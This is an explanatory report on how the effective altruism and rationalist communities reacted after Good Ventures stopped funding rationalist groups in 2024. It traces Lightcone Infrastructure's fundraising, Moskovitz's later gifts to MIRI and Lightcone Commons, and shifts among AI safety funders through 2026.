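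Listeners misread Habryka's position in the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. One concluded that Open Philanthropy was unable to evaluate unusual projects and had come to select staff who pleased its funders. Another objected that Habryka thought Open Philanthropy would do a fine job if Good Ventures let it. Habryka corrected this too. He believed that Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad even after allowing for the constraints from Good Ventures, though he was much less confident about that calculation. He thought it would probably be good for the world if Karnofsky still ran it.

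Few critics of the withdrawal went that far, and Habryka had said in 2024 that he expected most readers to disagree with him. His narrower arguments could still be right, but his view makes him an odd spokesman for people who only wanted Open Philanthropy to have its old freedom back.

One participant in the LessWrong thread objected that explaining the withdrawal entirely by Moskovitz's concern for his reputation ignored his sense of responsibility for what he funded, and made him look worse than he deserved. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the general account, and that he was uncomfortable accepting all the implications of what he had said.

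On the EA Forum, a reader who admitted to knowing little of the background took the objection further, arguing that if two people disagree about what counts as racism, it is unfair for one to say that the other only cares about appearances. The reader believed that Moskovitz's main objection was moral. That is a guess, but a fair warning against treating a moral objection as a lack of courage.

One LessWrong commenter, who had read only the transcript, called the episode a "self-indulgent whinge" and thought it could explain why Good Ventures had no interest in funding Lightcone.

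By then Moskovitz had deleted his forum account. Habryka later stopped posting on the EA Forum too, writing that he no longer saw how arguments or data presented there could change what the wider community did.

### Whether effective altruists should keep their distance

The withdrawal also prompted a debate about whether EA should keep any ties to the rationalists. Eleven days after Berger's post, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit published *Distancing EA from rationality is foolish* (Kulveit, 2024), which distinguished the Rationalist community, with its jargon and its centre in Berkeley, from rationality in the ordinary sense of reasoning from evidence and correcting one's own mistakes. Kulveit could see why people might want to leave the community, but argued that EA had inherited many of its habits of thought from the rationalists, so effective altruists who left would need to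 invest more in teaching people to reason well.

David Mathers replied that nobody was against reasoning well, any more than they were against kindness. He thought that rationalists were often not very rational in practice and were too open to racism and sexism, and that people could avoid them and still try to think clearly. Kulveit answered that the loss would come through neglect. After another reader, Vaidehi Agarwalla, asked for real examples, he gave two hypothetical ones. A conference organiser might drop a talk on prediction markets because it sounded too rationalist, or a funder might reject a website that taught reasoning because explaining the difference would take too much nuance.

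Kulveit gave one good illustration of how hard the separation would be. A commenter had suggested that effective altruists learn from the scientific sceptics instead of the Berkeley rationalists. Kulveit looked for introductory material from the sceptics and found a podcast, *Rationally Speaking*, whose host, Julia Galef, had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist organisation.

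Some replies welcomed the separation. In April 2025 a commenter called Yarrow wrote that if Moskovitz and Good Ventures were really finished with the rationalists, it was good news for them and probably for EA, and "a small victory for rationality". Yarrow thought that the rationalists' influence made effective altruists reason worse, and that calling themselves rationalists was arrogant branding. Yarrow could also find nothing about rationalists in Good Ventures' announcement and, ten months later, had to piece the decision together from Moskovitz's comments. Sarah Levin accepted that EA benefited from its association with the rationalists, but asked what the rationalists still got out of it.

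*I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, a personal essay drafted in May 2025 and published later, gave a warmer account. Its author had studied sociology, found LessWrong both off-putting and fascinating in 2011, and learned reasoning skills from its "picky and disagreeable" users. Before EA had a name, the site was one of the best places to discuss its ideas. A reader of the LessWrong version, titled *EA cares too little for accuracy or what's really important*, called the two movements "natural symbiotes". The reader thought that effective altruists put doing good first and rationalists put truth first, so EA organisations are more likely to persist with projects that look good but may do harm, and rationalists are more likely to object.

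## What happened to the affected groups and to the funding base

Lightcone's losses are the easiest to follow because Habryka details its finances in public fundraising appeals. Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million for Lightcone in 2022 and, in 2023, another $2.96 million over two years. The 2023 funding comprised $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory new projects, and a $370,000 exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work. Open Philanthropy had therefore begun to stop funding part of Lightcone before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal. It gave no reason with the exit grant, and this first exit may have had a different cause from the second.

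Lightcone's 2023 funding from Open Philanthropy came to about $1.5 million a year, or 0.2% of the $750 million Open Philanthropy gave annually at the time. That was half of the $3 million Lightcone tried to raise in late 2024. The comparison understates the funding's importance, because $1 million of that target was for a deferred mortgage payment on Lighthaven. Lightcone's ordinary yearly shortfall, after income from renting out the venue, was about $1.9 million, and a $1.5 million grant would have covered more than three-quarters of it.

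### Why Lightcone was short of money

Good Ventures was only one cause of the shortage, and probably not the largest. The FTX Future Fund had been another of Lightcone's three big funders. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sought to recover the money, and Lightcone returned about half of what the fund had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees. Habryka said the case took most of his energy in 2023.

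That left Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). About half of the people who recommend SFF's grants have had to sit out decisions on Lightcone, usually because they are friends of its staff. Tallinn and an associated organisation also put up $1.7 million towards the FTX settlement as an advance on later donations. In return, Tallinn pays only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone until the withheld half totals $1.29 million.

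In Lightcone Infrastructure's late-2024 appeal, Habryka estimated "extremely roughly" that Lightcone had lost two-thirds of its 2022 funding, a third each from FTX and Good Ventures. He estimated that another sixth would pay for the settlement and that a sixth remained. The settlement also resulted from FTX, so on these numbers FTX cost Lightcone about half of its funding and Good Ventures about a third.

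Much of the damage also came before June 2024. Habryka wrote that Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million during 2023, though some of that drop probably reflects the end of Lighthaven's $6 million renovation. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, two of the donors he had named to Moskovitz, gave $1 million each that year and helped keep Lightcone running.

Open Philanthropy might not have continued funding Lightcone even if Good Ventures had allowed it. Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, thought that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for bringing people into AI safety. But Rose also said that Good Ventures withdrew before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew, and was "not sure where we would have landed". Rose suspected that extra money does less for LessWrong than for many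 other grantees, since users write most of the site's content. Rose's assessment is much more cautious than Habryka's claim that all of Lightcone's past institutional funders consider it highly cost-effective.

### The fundraisers of 2024 and 2025

The first fundraiser closed on 19 January 2025 with just over $2.1 million. Habryka had expected to shut down or make very deep cuts if it raised less than $2 million. Lightcone considered borrowing against a neighbouring property on poor terms to cover the late mortgage payment, but grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 made the loan unnecessary. Habryka doubted that the EA Infrastructure Fund would give again, because he expected its next leaders to be more worried about being associated with Lightcone.

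Lightcone's donations in 2025 almost exactly matched the $3.1 million it spent beyond its venue income, so it reached December with less than a month's money in the bank. Its venue, Lighthaven, had revenue of $3.2 million against costs of $3.6 million. About $1.2 million of that revenue came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Open Philanthropy funds, so some of Good Ventures' money was probably still reaching Lighthaven as rent long after Moskovitz had said he no longer wanted to pay for the platform. MATS was about to move into its own building.

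In the December 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure said it needed about $2 million to continue as before and hoped for $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million, Habryka expected to close it, sell Lighthaven and find another home for LessWrong's content. SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million of donations. Lightcone had applied for 25%, but its debt to Tallinn halved the rate. The Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site, lists SFF's 2025 award to Lightcone as $661,000 plus $650,000. The second amount is a quarter of $2.6 million, so it is probably the matching offer before the halving. If so, Lightcone would have received much less than the full $1.3 million.

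Donors gave $1,457,155 through the online page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, which had a goal of $2 million. This was only about $57,000 above the point at which Habryka expected to close. The total was probably higher, because the appeal also invited people to send large gifts of cryptocurrency and other assets directly to Lightcone, and the online figure excludes SFF's match.

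Some LessWrong users doubted that Lightcone needed all this money. One asked whether the six core staff, who cost $1.4 million a year, could take half their salaries while the organisation was in danger. Habryka says he pays them about 70% of what they could earn in industry. Mikhail Samin advised people not to donate at all, partly because he thought LessWrong could run on far less than Lightcone spends. Another user gave $3,000 out of fairness, but thought that donations beyond the roughly $3 million needed to avoid deep cuts would probably do more good elsewhere.

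### Moskovitz gives to rationalists again

In 2026, Moskovitz started giving to rationalist organisations again. MIRI, which Benjamin Todd had listed among the groups that Good Ventures would not fund, ran its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and SFF matched $1.6 million of it, for a total of $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million. An anonymous donor then offered $2.9 million to close the gap, and soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

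Moskovitz's gift to MIRI was almost three times what the whole fundraiser had brought in, so he was almost certainly not avoiding everything rationalist by then. But a gift to one research and advocacy group is a smaller commitment than supporting a forum and a conference centre, where other people choose the speakers. MIRI thanked Moskovitz personally and did not mention Good Ventures, so the money may not have gone through the foundation or its advisers.

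His next step was closer to Habryka. In mid-2026 Lightcone launched a platform for donors who give away at least $100,000 a year. The launch post for Lightcone Commons gave a tentative list of funders for the first round, including:

- Jaan Tallinn, with $10 million if other donors put in the same amount
- Dustin Moskovitz, with about $5 million, rising to $10 million over the first year if the round went well
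- two anonymous donors, with at least $5 million between them
- the Long Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which make grants mainly on AI risk, with about $2 million each

Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had co-hosted the podcast on which Habryka criticised Good Ventures, planned to add about $200,000.

On the platform, each funder ranks the projects they would fund, or evaluators whose judgement they trust, in order of priority. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If Tallinn had a budget of $10 million and Moskovitz had $5 million, and both wanted to give a project $150,000, Tallinn would pay $100,000 and Moskovitz $50,000. If Moskovitz did not want the project, Tallinn could pay the full amount. Funders cannot veto each other's grants, and they don't have to pay until they have approved their own final lists.

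This answers part of Moskovitz's old complaint, since he can hand over most of the work and still refuse any particular grant. It doesn't remove the association, because Habryka runs the platform and is one of its evaluators, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Lightcone also charges a 3% fee, which on $5 million would be $150,000 before any discount for large donors. Moskovitz would be paying for a service rather than supporting LessWrong, but some of his money would again go to Lightcone.

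By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had settled its first round of grants, and Lightcone was still running LessWrong and Lighthaven. If every quarterly round moved $20 million, the full fee would bring in $2.4 million a year. That is more than the $2 million Lightcone needed for 2026, but the platform has its own costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, made the platform a focus of his yearly advice on where to give. He is one of its evaluators and earns a share of the grants made on his recommendation.

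*Closing the LTFF* announces that the managers of the Long Term Future Fund, one of the planned funders, decided to step back and close it. Some of them will continue making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Lightcone now houses. Lightcone nearly ran out of money at the end of 2025, and other groups now apply to it for funding.

### Digital minds and animals

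Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds on 1 October 2025, about sixteen months after the withdrawal. Berger announced this in a forum comment, before his staff had decided which programme should handle the grants or whether to invite open applications. Good Ventures also began to allow work in right-of-centre AI policy and macrostrategy, but would consider it only "on a case-by-case basis for now".

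Those last words matter because Moskovitz had said in 2024 that he had tried choosing case by case and it had failed. He may have come to trust his advisers' judgement more, or found these fields easier to judge than the rationalist community. Lightcone did not benefit. Two months later, Habryka wrote that Coefficient Giving still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist" against recommending Lightcone.

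Berger didn't consider the change "a huge update", because Open Philanthropy increasingly had other donors to whom it could send work that Good Ventures would not fund. By mid-2026, researchers on digital minds also had other places to apply. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory on the EA Forum, lists a Digital Minds Fund at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and names AI welfare as one of the main interests of Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit.

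It is much less clear who replaced the money for shrimp, insects and wild animals. Berger's October update mentioned none of them. In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $7 million for research on more humane ways to slaughter fish, which suggests that its farm animal programme was still interested in aquatic animals generally, but that money doesn't help groups that work on shrimp. Macroscopic also supports animal welfare and plans to give away $100 million in 2026, but that total doesn't show how much will go to animals or to which kinds.

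Public records could also omit some of the replacement money. In his March 2025 review, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's grants database generally leaves out grants that the organization advises for donors other than Good Ventures. A wild animal group could have found a new backer through Open Philanthropy without the grant appearing in the database.

### Did more donors arrive?

In 2024 Moskovitz had hoped that more donors would share the responsibility. Habryka disagreed with him about where those donors should go. He thought a large new donor should work through a separate institution, and he said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged two such efforts, SFF and Lightspeed Grants. Habryka had an interest in both, since Lightcone had helped to build SFF's software and ran Lightspeed Grants, a fast grant programme. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* named Tallinn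 as the programme's main funder. Habryka's argument for a separate institution doesn't depend on his complaint about Open Philanthropy, because a donor who relies on the same advisers as Good Ventures will probably hear about much the same grants.

Open Philanthropy recruited donors faster than Berger had expected. Its first pooled fund raised $104 million from the Gates Foundation, Good Ventures and several others to fight lead poisoning over four years. It also advised dozens of other donors on individual grants totaling tens of millions of dollars. In 2025 it announced a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress over three years. Good Ventures' *In the News* lists Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, among the backers. Berger said that Good Ventures would supply about $20 million a year, leaving about half of the fund to other donors.

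Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, which fitted this new role as an adviser to many donors. It directed more than $1 billion that year, the most in its history. In 2026 it started another multi-donor fund, for a vaccine against the bacterium Strep A, and hired Joe Huston to expand its advice to major philanthropists.

None of these large funds was for an area that Good Ventures had dropped. Berger warned that partners' money is "not fungible", meaning that a donor who joins to fight lead poisoning has not agreed to pay for anything else. Lightcone and MIRI instead got replacement money from individual donors, SFF and, in MIRI's case, Moskovitz himself. Habryka was right, at least about the rationalist groups, that other institutions would matter more than new Open Philanthropy clients.

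In AI safety as a whole, funding has become less concentrated. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives these estimates for seven of the larger funders, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
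| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |

Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from about 75% to 56%. The field still relies on it just as much in absolute terms, because Coefficient Giving's spending is set to rise by $600 million, more than all seven funders together gave in 2025. The numbers are rough, and some money may be counted twice. Moskovitz's money is in more than one row because he supports both Coefficient Giving and Lightcone Commons.

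Some of the new funders are a poor fit for the dropped groups. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI, while Habryka describes Lightcone's attitude to the AI companies as "relatively adversarial". Buterin and McCaleb, who stepped in for Good Ventures, both made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, and MIRI suspected that falling crypto prices had held back its fundraiser.

Habryka expects the next big donors to be employees of AI companies. In December 2025 he guessed that people at Anthropic might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026, especially if the company sold shares to the public. He thought they would manage to give away only about half of that, mostly because it takes time to build programmes that can distribute so much money.
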